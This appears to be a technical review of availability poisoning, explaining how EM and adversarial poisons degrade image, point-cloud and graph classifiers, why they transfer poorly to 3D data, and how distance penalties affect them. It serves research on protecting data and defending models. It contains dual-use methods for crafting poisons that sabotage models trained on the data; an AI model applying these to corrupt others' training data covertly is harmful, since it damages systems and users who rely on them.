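# Data poisoning attacks on point clouds and graph data

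## Availability poisoning, point clouds and graphs: the basics

Availability poisoning alters training data, but not the labels, so that a model trained on the data has low accuracy across clean test data in general. The alterations are usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers developed the best-known methods for images, which are fixed grids of pixels, and most of the published evidence still concerns images. Point clouds (sets of positions in space, such as those recorded by a laser scanner) and graphs (items with links between some of them) have no such grid, so methods that depend on one cannot be applied to them unchanged.

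Availability poisoning is easy to confuse with two better-known attacks. An adversarial example is a test input perturbed to fool a trained model, and it leaves the model unchanged. A backdoor attack changes the training data to plant a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so it keeps its clean accuracy, which availability poisoning is meant to destroy. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) also distinguishes integrity attacks, which poison training data so that the model misclassifies particular test items. The terms "generalization attacks", "delusive attacks" and "unlearnable examples" all refer to much the same thing as availability poisoning.

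### The poisoner and the trainer

The poisoner alters the data before release, and the trainer collects the released data and trains a model on them. Papers differ on which one they call the attacker. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021), the poisoner is the attacker and the trainer is the victim. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) calls the poisoner, who owns the data, the defender and the trainer the attacker.

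The disagreement comes from the two motives for poisoning. A saboteur wants somebody's model to fail, while a data owner wants to make photographs, scans or records useless to anyone who trains on them without permission. The mathematics is the same in both cases. *Toward Availability Attacks in 3D Point Clouds* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) cites a report of an insurance company that illicitly acquired biomedical data to build a model for predicting chronic disease. Fowl and colleagues had social media companies in mind, which could perturb their users' pictures before publishing them and keep the commercial advantage of the originals. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats protective intent as the main difference between unlearnable data and availability poisoning, but warns that the same tools could be used for anti-competitive ends.

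The poisoner usually has the clean examples and their labels but does not know the trainer's architecture, initial weights or training routine. The poisoner therefore trains a surrogate model to stand in for the unknown one and uses it to compute the poison. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* that the poisoner cannot change the data after publishing it, so the poison has to withstand future countermeasures.

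Most experiments also assume that the poisoner controls all of the training data. This assumption fits a company that publishes its own dataset, and the results depend heavily on it. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. With every image poisoned, a ResNet-18 (a common image network) reached 19.93% accuracy on clean test images. With 80% of the images poisoned, it reached 86.85%, slightly more than the 84.30% it reached when trained on only the clean 20%.

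Liu and colleagues offer a reason. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data carries poison, and write $L_u$ and $L_c$ for the average loss (the training error measure) on poisoned and on clean examples. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta[\alpha\nabla L_u + (1-\alpha)\nabla L_c]$. If the two gradients are orthogonal, the poisoned term drops out of the change in clean loss, which to first order is

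$$\Delta L_c = -\eta(1-\alpha)\,\lVert\nabla L_c\rVert^2 .$$

The model still learns from the clean examples, but more slowly. The orthogonality is an assumption of the theorem, although Liu and colleagues report measurements that support it.

A modest supply of clean data rescues the model, which nearly defeats a saboteur. This matters less to a data owner, because the poisoned examples still add very little to the trainer's model. An owner who controls a whole class is better protected. When Huang and colleagues poisoned all the training pictures of 50 people in a face dataset with 10,575 identities, the model recognised clean pictures of those 50 only 16% of the time, against 86% for everybody else.

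### The ideal objective and why nobody solves it

Let $x_i$ be a training example with label $y_i$, $\delta_i$ the perturbation that the poisoner adds to it, and $f(\cdot\,;\theta)$ a network with weights $\theta$. The poisoner would like to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta^*(\delta)),y)\big],\qquad \theta^*(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i),$$

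where $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of clean data. The expression on the right describes the trainer, who picks the weights that best fit the poisoned examples. The expression on the left describes the poisoner, who picks the perturbations that make those weights as bad as possible on clean data. A problem of this shape, in which one choice depends on the solution of another optimisation problem, is a bi-level optimisation.

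Researchers can solve the inner problem exactly for simple models such as support vector machines, but not for neural networks. To improve $\delta$ by a single gradient step, the poisoner has to know how the final test loss changes with $\delta$. That loss depends on the final weights, which result from thousands of training updates that each depended on $\delta$. As Fowl and colleagues explain, the poisoner would have to unroll the entire training procedure and propagate gradients back through it to take that one step. Every practical method therefore replaces the ideal objective with one that requires less computation.

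The perturbation also has to stay small. For images the usual requirement is $\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\epsilon$, where the $\ell_p$ norm measures the size of the change. With the common choice $p=\infty$ and $\epsilon=8/255$, no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. After each update, the poisoner enforces this limit by projection, which clips any value outside the permitted range to the nearest end of that range. Projection is exact and takes little computation because each pixel of the poisoned image has one fixed counterpart in the clean image.

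### Two approximations for images

Huang and colleagues introduced the error-minimising poison (EM) in 2021. Rather than maximise the loss on clean data, they minimise the loss on the poisoned training data, over both the weights and the perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta;\theta),y)\Big].$$

Their idea was that an example with almost no loss produces almost no gradient, so the model takes little from its real content. The procedure alternates. The surrogate first trains on the current poisoned images for a small number of steps, 10 in the case of CIFAR-10. The poisoner then freezes the surrogate and updates each image 20 times by

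$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_t-a\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x'_t;\theta),y))\big),$$

where $a$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection. This routine is projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of making adversarial examples, here with the sign reversed so that the loss falls. The two stages repeat until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the poisoned images. Huang and colleagues keep the surrogate's training short on purpose, probably because a surrogate that had already fitted the images themselves would leave the noise very little loss to remove. On CIFAR-10 the result was the fall to 19.93% already mentioned, from 94.77% with clean training data.

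The procedure above gives each image its own perturbation. In a class-wise version, all images in a class share a single perturbation. This version takes less computation to make and lowers accuracy further (to 16.42% on the same network), but it is easier to expose.

The error-maximising poison, which Fowl and colleagues call adversarial poisoning (hence AP), goes in the opposite direction. The poisoner trains a network on clean data, fixes its weights $\theta^*$, and then makes a strong adversarial example out of every training image:

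$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_i\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),y_i).$$

The problem is no longer bi-level, because the weights $\theta^*$ stay fixed while the poisoner optimises the perturbations. A variant chooses a wrong class $g(y)$ for each true class $y$ and pushes every image of class $y$ towards it by minimising $\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),g(y_i))$.

Huang and colleagues found that error-maximising noise, made with 20 PGD steps, hardly hindered training when each image had its own perturbation. Fowl and colleagues later used 250 steps, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 94.56% to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. The choice of variant mattered more on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Accuracy there fell from 66.56% to 36.63% with the plain version and to 1.45% with the class-targeted one.

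Fowl and colleagues convincingly explain why the score falls below chance. An adversarial perturbation that makes a network classify a dog as a cat adds real but faint cat features to the image. The trainer's network learns to associate those features with the label "dog" and later assigns that label to clean images of cats. To test this, they relabelled the poisoned images with the classes predicted by the poisoner's network, and training on the relabelled set brought accuracy back up to 75.69%. A trainer cannot relabel the data this way because it requires the poisoner's network.

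### Shortcuts

EM lowers the loss and AP raises it, yet both ruin the trainer's model. The leading explanation is that both create shortcuts, which are simple patterns that predict the label in the training data but are absent from clean test data. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested how well a linear classifier could predict the label from the perturbations alone, using perturbations from several methods. It fitted 100% of the EM perturbations and between 91.5% and 100% of the AP ones, compared with 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Unlike natural images, these perturbations are therefore linearly separable, meaning that a linear classifier can sort them perfectly, or very nearly so.

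Yu and colleagues then reversed the experiment. They drew random patterns that were linearly separable by construction, with no surrogate and no optimisation, and added them to the images. They concluded that separability is enough to make a poison work. Figures from Liu and colleagues, obtained independently in 2026, agree: these synthetic patterns left a CIFAR-10 model at 23.92%, against 24.82% for EM and 19.11% for class-targeted AP. (The size limits differed, so the comparison is only approximate.)

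Liu and colleagues pushed the idea further by making poisons with a linear classifier as the only surrogate. Their loss has two parts,

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_{\mathrm{lin}}(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x-\delta),\text{uniform}\big),$$

with $\lambda=0.9$. The first part is small when the linear classifier can read the label off the perturbation alone. The second part is small when the classifier, given the altered image $x-\delta$, spreads its prediction evenly over all classes, so that the picture itself offers it little help. The poisoner publishes $x-\delta$. Making the poison for CIFAR-10 took about 41 seconds, against 1,650 seconds for EM and some 40,000 for class-targeted AP, and ResNet-18 accuracy fell from 92.11% to 12.77%. They also moved perturbations from training images onto randomly chosen clean test images, and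 the trained network gave the label that belonged to the perturbation in 96.36% of cases. It is hard to ask for a plainer demonstration of a shortcut.

Their broader hypothesis, that poisons work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones, has less direct support. They measured linearity by how much accuracy a model loses under a one-step adversarial attack, and found larger losses after training on half-poisoned data for all eight methods they compared. But a network that relies on faint, brittle features would also lose accuracy under such an attack, whether or not it had become more linear.

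Poisons do not have to be linearly separable to work. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed this with autoregressive poisons, which are synthetic noise in which each pixel value follows from its neighbours by a fixed rule. A linear classifier fits these perturbations with only 39.58% accuracy, compared with 53.88% for clean images in their set-up, yet the poisons still work. The perturbations may well be shortcuts for a convolutional network, which is good at detecting such local rules. The shortcut account can therefore still hold if "simple" means simple for the network in question, which a linear test will not always reveal.

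When the shortcut is linear, the trainer can find and remove it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fit a linear classifier to the poisoned images, expecting it to learn the pattern, and then remove from every image the component along the classifier's directions. They report that this often beats adversarial training, the standard countermeasure, on class-wise poisons and takes a fraction of the computation. In adversarial training, the trainer perturbs the examples afresh at every step and fits the perturbed versions. This restored accuracy to 83.01% against AP in tests by Fowl and colleagues and to about 85% against EM in tests by Huang and colleagues. Against the linear-surrogate poison it gave 79.25%, compared with 80.59% for the same training on clean data. Liu and colleagues count the extra computation that adversarial training requires as a practical victory for the poisoner, which seems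 to overstate the poisoner's success.

### Are poisoned images really unlearnable?

A network with low test accuracy can still have learnt useful features from poisoned data. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 and retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. After AP, accuracy rose to as much as 69.99%. After EM, it reached 39.56%, barely above the 35.97% that the same procedure gave with a network of random weights. These results show that AP leaves a good deal of useful information in the network, while EM leaves very little. Retraining the last layer is not a way to recover the data, however, because Fowl and colleagues trained a network to 82.30% on 5,000 clean images alone.

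*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) reached a compatible view of AP by measuring the largest change in training loss that a small change to one layer's weights can cause. Ye and colleagues take a low value to mean that training is no longer accomplishing much. Most poisons lowered this value but AP did not, so they class AP as conventional poisoning rather than true unlearnability. The measure needs some care, because a network that had already driven its loss to zero through a shortcut might also show low values. The study also tested poisoned images on tasks other than classification. On Taskonomy, a dataset with several kinds of label per image, EM had only a slight effect on a model trained jointly for scene classification, keypoint detection, depth estimation and segmentation. Ye and colleagues suspect that a shortcut tied to class labels is of little use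 for estimating depth. They also think that poisons have less effect because joint training is difficult even on clean data.

The result that most undermines image poisons comes from a more ordinary situation, in which trainers adapt a network that somebody else has already trained on a large dataset. They seldom start from random weights. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, simulated this by loading pretrained weights into a ResNet-18, freezing two of its four blocks, and training the rest on poisoned CIFAR-10. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images. NTGA, the subject of Hapuarachchi and Xiong's review, is a poison computed from a mathematical approximation to very wide networks.

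| Training data | Trained from scratch | First two blocks frozen | Last two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.40 | 90.54 | 93.42 |
| EM | 18.47 | 64.93 | 43.15 |
| NTGA | 11.83 | 67.12 | 14.57 |
| Autoregressive | 13.91 | 79.27 | 12.41 |

Freezing the early blocks undoes much of the poison's effect. Wang and colleagues argue that early layers already trained to respond to natural edges and textures filter out most of a pattern that resembles neither, and that frozen layers cannot adapt to it. They also designed a poison that imitates natural features in the early layers, and report that it remains more effective. Even so, the older figures overstate the protection an owner could expect today, because nearly all of them come from networks trained from scratch.

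### Point clouds

A point cloud is a set of $n$ points, each with three coordinates, that together trace the surface of an object or a scene. Self-driving cars, medical scanners and face recognition systems produce or use them. A computer stores the cloud as a table with $n$ rows and three columns, but the order of the rows is arbitrary. A chair with 1,000 points therefore has $1000!$ equally valid tables, and a classifier should give the same answer for all of them, a property called permutation invariance. An ordinary image network lacks this property, since shuffling the pixels of a photograph destroys the picture.

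PointNet, which Charles Qi and colleagues introduced in 2017, obtains the property by a simple construction. Leaving aside some steps that align the object, the network computes

$$f(\{x_1,\dots,x_n\})=\gamma\Big(\max_{j=1,\dots,n} h(x_j)\Big).$$

Here $h$ is a small network, the same for every point, that turns a point into a long list of numbers, typically 1,024. The maximum keeps the largest value that any point achieved at each position in the list. A second network, $\gamma$, classifies the object from the resulting 1,024 numbers. Since the maximum of a set does not depend on the order of its members, the classification does not depend on the order of the points. If one of the numbers grows with height, for example, its maximum depends on the height of the topmost point, which would help to tell a chair with a back from a stool.

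Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each of 1,024 positions, so at most 1,024 points can supply the values that remain. In practice the number is often far smaller, because one point can supply the maximum in many positions. A point that supplies no maximum can move a little without changing the output, while a single stray point far from the surface may supply the maximum in several positions. Later networks such as PointNet++ and DGCNN also compare each point with its neighbours, so a point's influence depends on what lies around it.

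Writing a poisoned cloud as $x+\delta$ pairs each original point with a moved one, much as each pixel in an image is paired with its altered version. The released set doesn't include this pairing, so work on point clouds often measures change with the Chamfer distance, which averages the squared distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud.

### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds; in a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. Each node usually has a list of features, such as the type of atom or the words in an abstract. A feature table $X$, with one row per node, and an adjacency matrix $A$ together represent the graph. The entry of $A$ in row $u$ and column $v$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$, and 0 otherwise. The numbering of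 the nodes is as arbitrary as the order of points in a cloud. Renumbering them reorders the rows of $X$ and both the rows and columns of $A$, but it should not change a classifier's predictions.

Graph neural networks satisfy this requirement by message passing. Every node $v$ starts with its own features as a vector $h_v^{(0)}$. In each round it collects vectors from its neighbours $N(v)$, combines them in a way that ignores their order (a sum, for example), and updates its own vector:

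$$h_v^{(k)}=\phi\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \sum_{u\in N(v)}\psi\big(h_u^{(k-1)}\big)\Big).$$

The functions $\phi$ and $\psi$ are small trainable networks that all nodes share. After one round, a carbon atom's vector reflects the atoms bonded to it, and after two rounds it also reflects the atoms bonded to those. In $k$ rounds, information travels at most $k$ edges.

To classify whole graphs, for instance to predict whether a molecule is toxic, the network pools all the node vectors into one, much as PointNet pools points, and classifies the result. The training set is then a collection of separate graphs, and each graph is one example, like an image in CIFAR-10. To classify nodes, for instance to assign a topic to every paper in a citation network, the network predicts each node's label from that node's vector. There may be only one graph, containing both training and test nodes, and a change near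 one node alters the vectors of every node within $k$ edges. The poisoner can adjust numerical node features by small amounts, as with pixels, but an edge is either present or absent, so it can only be added or removed.

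## Why image poisons work badly on point clouds

EM and AP need little more than a network that can pass gradients back to its input. PointNet and its successors can do this, so a poisoner can run both methods on point clouds by perturbing coordinates instead of colours. The methods usually work less well than on images. Some of the poisons do far less damage to the trainer's model, and almost all of them deform the objects enough for a person to notice. This is partly because the methods rely on properties of images that point clouds lack.

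### What a point set lacks

Class-wise noise works on images because each pixel has a fixed position, so the same pattern changes the same pixels in every picture of a dog. In a collection of point clouds, a poisoner could add the same table of shifts, with one row per point, to every chair. But row 17 may hold a point on a leg in one chair and a point on the backrest in the next, so the table distorts the two chairs differently. Only a table with identical rows changes all the chairs alike, by moving each chair as a whole. In *Unlearnable 3D Point Clouds*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reject such translations as a poison because routine pre-processing defeats them too easily.

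A poisoner who perturbs each example separately avoids this difficulty, because each shift only has to suit one cloud. The poisoner also knows which original point each shifted point came from, so an ordinary $\ell_p$ norm can measure the change. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) used such a norm in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* when they shifted existing points to fool a trained PointNet. They needed a different measure when they added points, because a new point has no original to compare it with.

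Other image poisons, such as autoregressive poisons and those that apply a different convolution filter to each class, work through a pixel's neighbours. A convolution filter replaces every pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that these methods operate in pixel space and cannot be applied directly to points. A filter needs a neighbour at a fixed offset, such as one step to the left, and a colour value to read there. In a point cloud, neighbours lie at irregular distances and in irregular directions, and a point has no value apart from its position. Averaging the positions of nearby points would move the points and change the shape. PointNet would also be a poor target for a local pattern, because it processes every point separately before it takes the maximum.

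### Why small shifts are visible

An image also hides small changes well. The usual limit on changes to a colour value, 8/255, is about 3% of the value's range. Zhu and colleagues limited changes in point clouds to 0.08 on coordinates that run from −1 to 1, which is 4% of the range. Although these percentages are similar, the changes look very different to a viewer.

*Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation based on research into human vision. The textures and patterns in a photograph hide faint pixel noise. A point cloud has no texture or shading, so people recognise the object mainly by depth and outline, and a few stray points add spikes to the outline.

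An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.08 applies to each coordinate separately, so a point can move by 0.08 along all three axes at once and end up $\sqrt{3}\times 0.08\approx 0.14$ from where it started. If 1,024 points covered a sphere of radius 1 evenly, neighbouring points would be about 0.12 apart. A point can therefore move off the surface by more than the distance to its neighbours, making it visibly an outlier.

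The limit also applies equally to harmless and harmful movements. Sliding a point 0.08 along a flat tabletop barely changes how the table looks, while raising it 0.08 above the surface forms a spike. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*, object to $\ell_p$ norms in general because they do not favour shifts along the surface.

Researchers disagree about whether small shifts are conspicuous. Xiang and colleagues fooled PointNet every time with shifts that they describe as unnoticeable, but Wen and colleagues examined examples made by the same method and considered the manipulation easy to see. Even if Xiang's team is right, the finding would have little bearing on AP. Xiang's team searched for the smallest shift that changed the network's answer, while AP runs for 250 steps and keeps moving the points long after the network has given a wrong answer.

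### Chamfer and Hausdorff distance

A better measure would ignore the order of the rows and compare the clouds as sets. The Chamfer distance does this by pairing each point with its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. For a cloud $x$ with $n$ points and a cloud $x'$ with $n'$ points,

$$D_c(x,x')=\frac1n\sum_{p\in x}\min_{q\in x'}\lVert p-q\rVert_2^2+\frac1{n'}\sum_{q\in x'}\min_{p\in x}\lVert q-p\rVert_2^2 .$$

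The Hausdorff distance replaces the average with a maximum. In the version that Xiang's and Wen's teams use, it looks only from the altered cloud $x'$ to the clean one:

$$D_h(x,x')=\max_{q\in x'}\min_{p\in x}\lVert q-p\rVert_2^2 .$$

If the four corners of a square, $(0,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, are listed again starting from the second, every row of the table changes by 1 in one coordinate, more than twelve times the 0.08 limit. Both set distances are still zero because the two clouds contain the same points. Two different changes to the square's shape can also have the same Chamfer distance. Raising all four corners by 0.1 makes every squared gap 0.01, and the two averages add up to 0.02. Raising a single corner by 0.2 makes one squared gap of 0.04, which averages to 0.01 over the four points in each direction and also adds up to 0.02.

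| Change to the square | Largest coordinate change | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the rows | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise every corner by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Raise one corner by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

A slight lift of the whole square and a single spike can have the same Chamfer distance from the original, but their Hausdorff distances differ. This weakness of the Chamfer distance grows with the number of points. Raising one point out of $n$ by $h$ gives a Chamfer distance of about $2h^2/n$, and raising all of them by $s$ gives $2s^2$, so the spike can be $\sqrt n$ times as high as the lift for the same Chamfer distance, or 32 times as high with 1,024 points. Wen and colleagues add a Hausdorff term to their objective for this reason, along with a term that compares the curvature of the two surfaces.

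Definitions of Chamfer distance vary, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) takes the larger of the two averages instead of their sum and leaves the distances unsquared. Xiang and colleagues use only the average from the altered points to the clean ones, and call it a "Chamfer measurement" because it violates the triangle inequality, which a true distance must satisfy. The two-sided version violates it too. For single points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the Chamfer distance is 2 from 0 to 1 and 2 from 1 to 2, but 8 from 0 to 2.

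### The projection problem

If the image methods used a Chamfer limit, $D_c(x,x')\le\epsilon$, instead of the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the projection after each update would have to find the nearest cloud within the limit rather than clip each number separately. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difficulty of this projection to the minimum in the Chamfer formula.

The half of the formula that runs from poisoned points to clean ones is easy to handle, even with the minimum. The poisoner could find the nearest clean point for every poisoned point and shorten all the gaps by the same factor until their average met the limit. The other half is harder because it requires a poisoned point near every clean point. Suppose two poisoned points have drifted towards the same corner of the square and left another corner bare. One of them has to go back, and which one needs the smaller move depends on where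 the remaining points are. If the poisoner could fix in advance which points count as each other's nearest neighbours, the limit would become an ordinary quadratic inequality and the projection would be routine. But each of the $n$ clean points could have any of the $n$ poisoned points as its nearest neighbour, which makes $n^n$ combinations. That is 256 for the square and more than $10^{3000}$ for a cloud of 1,024 points, and the nearest permitted cloud might belong to any of them.

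Projection is feasible for some other set distances. Liu, Yu and Su limited the one-sided Hausdorff distance from the altered points to the object's surface, which they represented by a mesh of triangles fitted to the clean points. This distance is the largest gap between any altered point and the surface, so they could check each point separately and pull back any that exceeded the limit. The limit lets points slide freely along the surface, but it does not require them to cover the object, so they could all gather in one spot.

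Researchers who want to use the Chamfer distance generally add a penalty $\beta D_c(x+\delta,x)$ to the loss that the poisoner minimises, instead of imposing a hard limit. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly distance is penalised. This needs no projection, because the gradient of the Chamfer distance is easy to compute from the current nearest neighbours. Work on adversarial examples had already used this approach, and Zhu and colleagues adopted it for poisons, with side effects that the next section describes. A poisoner could also enforce a hard limit by shrinking the whole perturbation until the cloud met it, although the result would seldom be the nearest permitted cloud.

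### How much damage EM and AP do

Before adding any penalty, Zhu and colleagues tested EM and AP nearly in their original form, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.08. They updated the EM poison with 10 PGD steps at a time and the AP poison with 250 smaller steps. The conditions favoured the poisoner, who altered the entire training set and used a surrogate with the same architecture as the trainer's network. All clouds had 1,024 points.

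The main dataset was ModelNet40, a collection of computer-aided design models in 40 categories such as aeroplanes, chairs and bottles, with 9,843 clouds for training and 2,468 for testing. ScanObjectNN is much smaller, with 2,309 training clouds and 581 test clouds, and contains scans of real objects in 15 categories. Zhu's team also used the Basel Face Model 2017 to generate three-dimensional faces, producing 50 clouds for each of 100 identities, with 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test data.

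| Data | Network | Clean | EM | AP | Targeted AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | PointNet | 90.70 | 82.98 | 69.37 | 61.95 |
| ModelNet40 | PointNet++ | 93.06 | 82.41 | 89.26 | 56.33 |
| ModelNet40 | DGCNN | 92.64 | 80.72 | 78.04 | 57.45 |
| ScanObjectNN | PointNet | 74.87 | 63.68 | 49.91 | 49.74 |
| ScanObjectNN | PointNet++ | 85.54 | 66.78 | 54.04 | 34.77 |
| ScanObjectNN | DGCNN | 81.07 | 46.82 | 32.01 | 26.68 |
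| Faces | PointNet | 98.1 | 53.5 | 76.1 | 46.9 |

The image poisons are weak on ModelNet40. EM lowers PointNet's accuracy by less than 8 percentage points, whereas it lowered a ResNet-18's by about 75 on CIFAR-10. Plain AP hardly affects PointNet++. Targeted AP is the most effective, but all three networks still score above 56%, compared with 2.5% for random guessing among 40 classes. Two newer networks, PCT and PointMLP, show a similar pattern. Their largest drop was from 93.84% to 45.34%, for PointMLP under targeted AP.

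Some image poisons work well on the other datasets, so their failure to transfer is not general. Targeted AP cuts DGCNN's accuracy from 81.07% to 26.68% on ScanObjectNN, and it more than halves PointNet's accuracy on faces. AP is also strong on IntrA, a medical dataset of blood vessel segments from inside the skull, each either healthy or with an aneurysm (1,619 for training, 406 for testing). Zhu's team measured performance there by the F1-score, which combines the share of aneurysms that the model finds with the share of its aneurysm predictions that are correct. DGCNN's score fell from 0.741 to 0.417 with EM and to 0.175 with AP. Targeted AP gave almost the same score, 0.179, as expected when there is only one wrong class to target. These scores are not directly comparable with accuracy, because the F1-score gives no credit for correctly classified healthy segments and can be very low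 even when most predictions are right.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that ScanObjectNN is easier to poison because scanned objects are harder to learn, as the lower clean accuracy indicates. The face data do not fit this explanation. They are synthetic and PointNet learns them almost perfectly, yet EM and targeted AP both do much more damage on them than on ModelNet40. Size could matter, since ModelNet40 has more than twice as many training clouds as any of the other three datasets. The kind of distinction the network has to make could also matter. A shift of 0.08 is too small to make an aeroplane look like a bottle, but it may well be larger than the differences between two faces or between a healthy vessel and one with a small bulge. No experiment in the study separates these possibilities.

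### Whether anyone would notice

The visual results are much more uniform. On ModelNet40, Zhu and colleagues found that clouds look nearly unchanged when their Chamfer distance is below $10^{-3}$ and severely deformed when it is above. None of the three methods stayed below this threshold on ModelNet40 with any of the five networks. With PointNet as the surrogate, EM reached $2.97\times10^{-3}$, AP $2.73\times10^{-3}$ and targeted AP $2.67\times10^{-3}$, close to three times the threshold.

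The Hausdorff distances suggest that the poisoned clouds have spikes as well as general roughness. Zhu's team give no formula for this distance, but their values fit the squared form above. A point that moves by the full 0.08 along all three axes ends up a squared distance of $3\times0.08^2=0.0192$ from where it started. AP's value with PointNet was 0.0170, so the typical poisoned cloud must contain at least one point almost as far from the clean cloud as the limit allows.

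The $10^{-3}$ threshold appears to be a rule of thumb for ModelNet40, and it does not carry over to the face data. Targeted AP had a Chamfer distance of only $0.73\times10^{-3}$ on faces, but Zhu's team still report that the methods with an $\ell_\infty$ limit badly disrupt the contours and produce outliers. People probably notice smaller defects in a face than in a bookshelf, and a Chamfer distance gives little weight to a few stray points. On IntrA, the same methods largely destroyed the structure of the vessels. That would be a serious drawback for a hospital that wants to publish scans that doctors can read but companies cannot train on. Visible spikes are also a problem for a saboteur, because they give the trainer a reason to discard or clean the data.

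The failure to stay hidden is the more general of the two, since it affects EM and AP on every dataset for which Zhu's team show pictures, including those where the poison works well. The failure of strength is serious on ModelNet40, especially for EM, and uneven elsewhere. The two are linked, because lowering the 0.08 limit could make the clouds look better but would presumably weaken the poison. The fall to 26.68% on ScanObjectNN came with a large Chamfer distance, $1.31\times10^{-3}$, so it is weak evidence that AP would succeed there as an imperceptible poison.

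A generous $\ell_\infty$ limit also doesn't make the best use of the distortion it allows. FC-EM, a method that Zhu's team designed for point clouds, reduced PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 59.52% under the 0.08 limit. With a Chamfer penalty, it reduced accuracy to 27.67% at only a fifth of the Chamfer distance. One likely reason is that sliding points along the surface adds little to the penalty, so the poisoner can rearrange them without creating spikes.

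## How a distance penalty weakens the poison

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the $\ell_\infty$ limit with a Chamfer penalty, FC-EM became both stronger and less visible, but EM and AP usually became weaker. They call this weakening "degeneracy". The optimised poison shrinks or loses its effect because a small or harmless poison gives a better value of the penalised objective. They prove one version of this claim for EM and another for AP. The short proofs show why a penalty suits these two methods badly, but they explain only part of the experimental results.

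### The penalised objectives

Regularised error-minimisation (REG-EM) keeps the two minimisations of EM and adds the penalty to the loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta;\theta),y)+\beta\,D_c(x+\delta,x)\big].$$

Regularised adversarial poisoning (REG-AP) starts as AP does, with a surrogate trained on clean data whose weights $\theta^*$ then stay fixed. The poisoner subtracts the penalty from the loss that the perturbations are meant to raise:

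$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta;\theta^*),y)-\beta\,D_c(x+\delta,x)\big].$$

In the targeted version, the poisoner instead minimises the sum of the penalty and the loss towards a chosen wrong class. All three methods drop the $\ell_\infty$ limit. $\beta$ was 1 in the main experiments.

Under a hard limit, every perturbation within the limit is equally acceptable, so the poisoner gains nothing by making one smaller. (Edit budgets, which cap the number of edges that a poisoner may change in a graph, work the same way.) A penalty instead grows with distance, so a larger perturbation is worthwhile only if it improves the loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

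### A bound on the size of the poison

The theorem for REG-EM compares the optimum with one particular alternative, which is to leave the data alone and train the best possible clean model. Write $\mathcal{L}(S;\theta)$ for the average loss on the clean training set $S$, $\mathcal{L}(S_\delta;\theta)$ for the average loss on the poisoned set, and $\bar D_c(\delta)$ for the average Chamfer distance between the two. Define

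$$a_{\text{clean}}=\min_\theta\mathcal{L}(S;\theta),\qquad a_{\text{poisoned}}=\min_{\theta,\delta}\mathcal{L}(S_\delta;\theta).$$

These are the lowest losses that any surrogate can reach on clean data and on data that the poisoner may alter freely. Leaving the data alone gives a total of $a_{\text{clean}}$, because an unaltered cloud incurs no penalty. The optimum $(\theta^*,\delta^*)$ cannot be worse than this, so

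$$\mathcal{L}(S_{\delta^*};\theta^*)+\beta\,\bar D_c(\delta^*)\le a_{\text{clean}}.$$

The first term on the left is at least $a_{\text{poisoned}}$, by definition. Subtracting that minimum from both sides and dividing by $\beta$ gives the theorem:

$$\bar D_c(\delta^*)\le\frac{1}{\beta}\big(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{poisoned}}\big).$$

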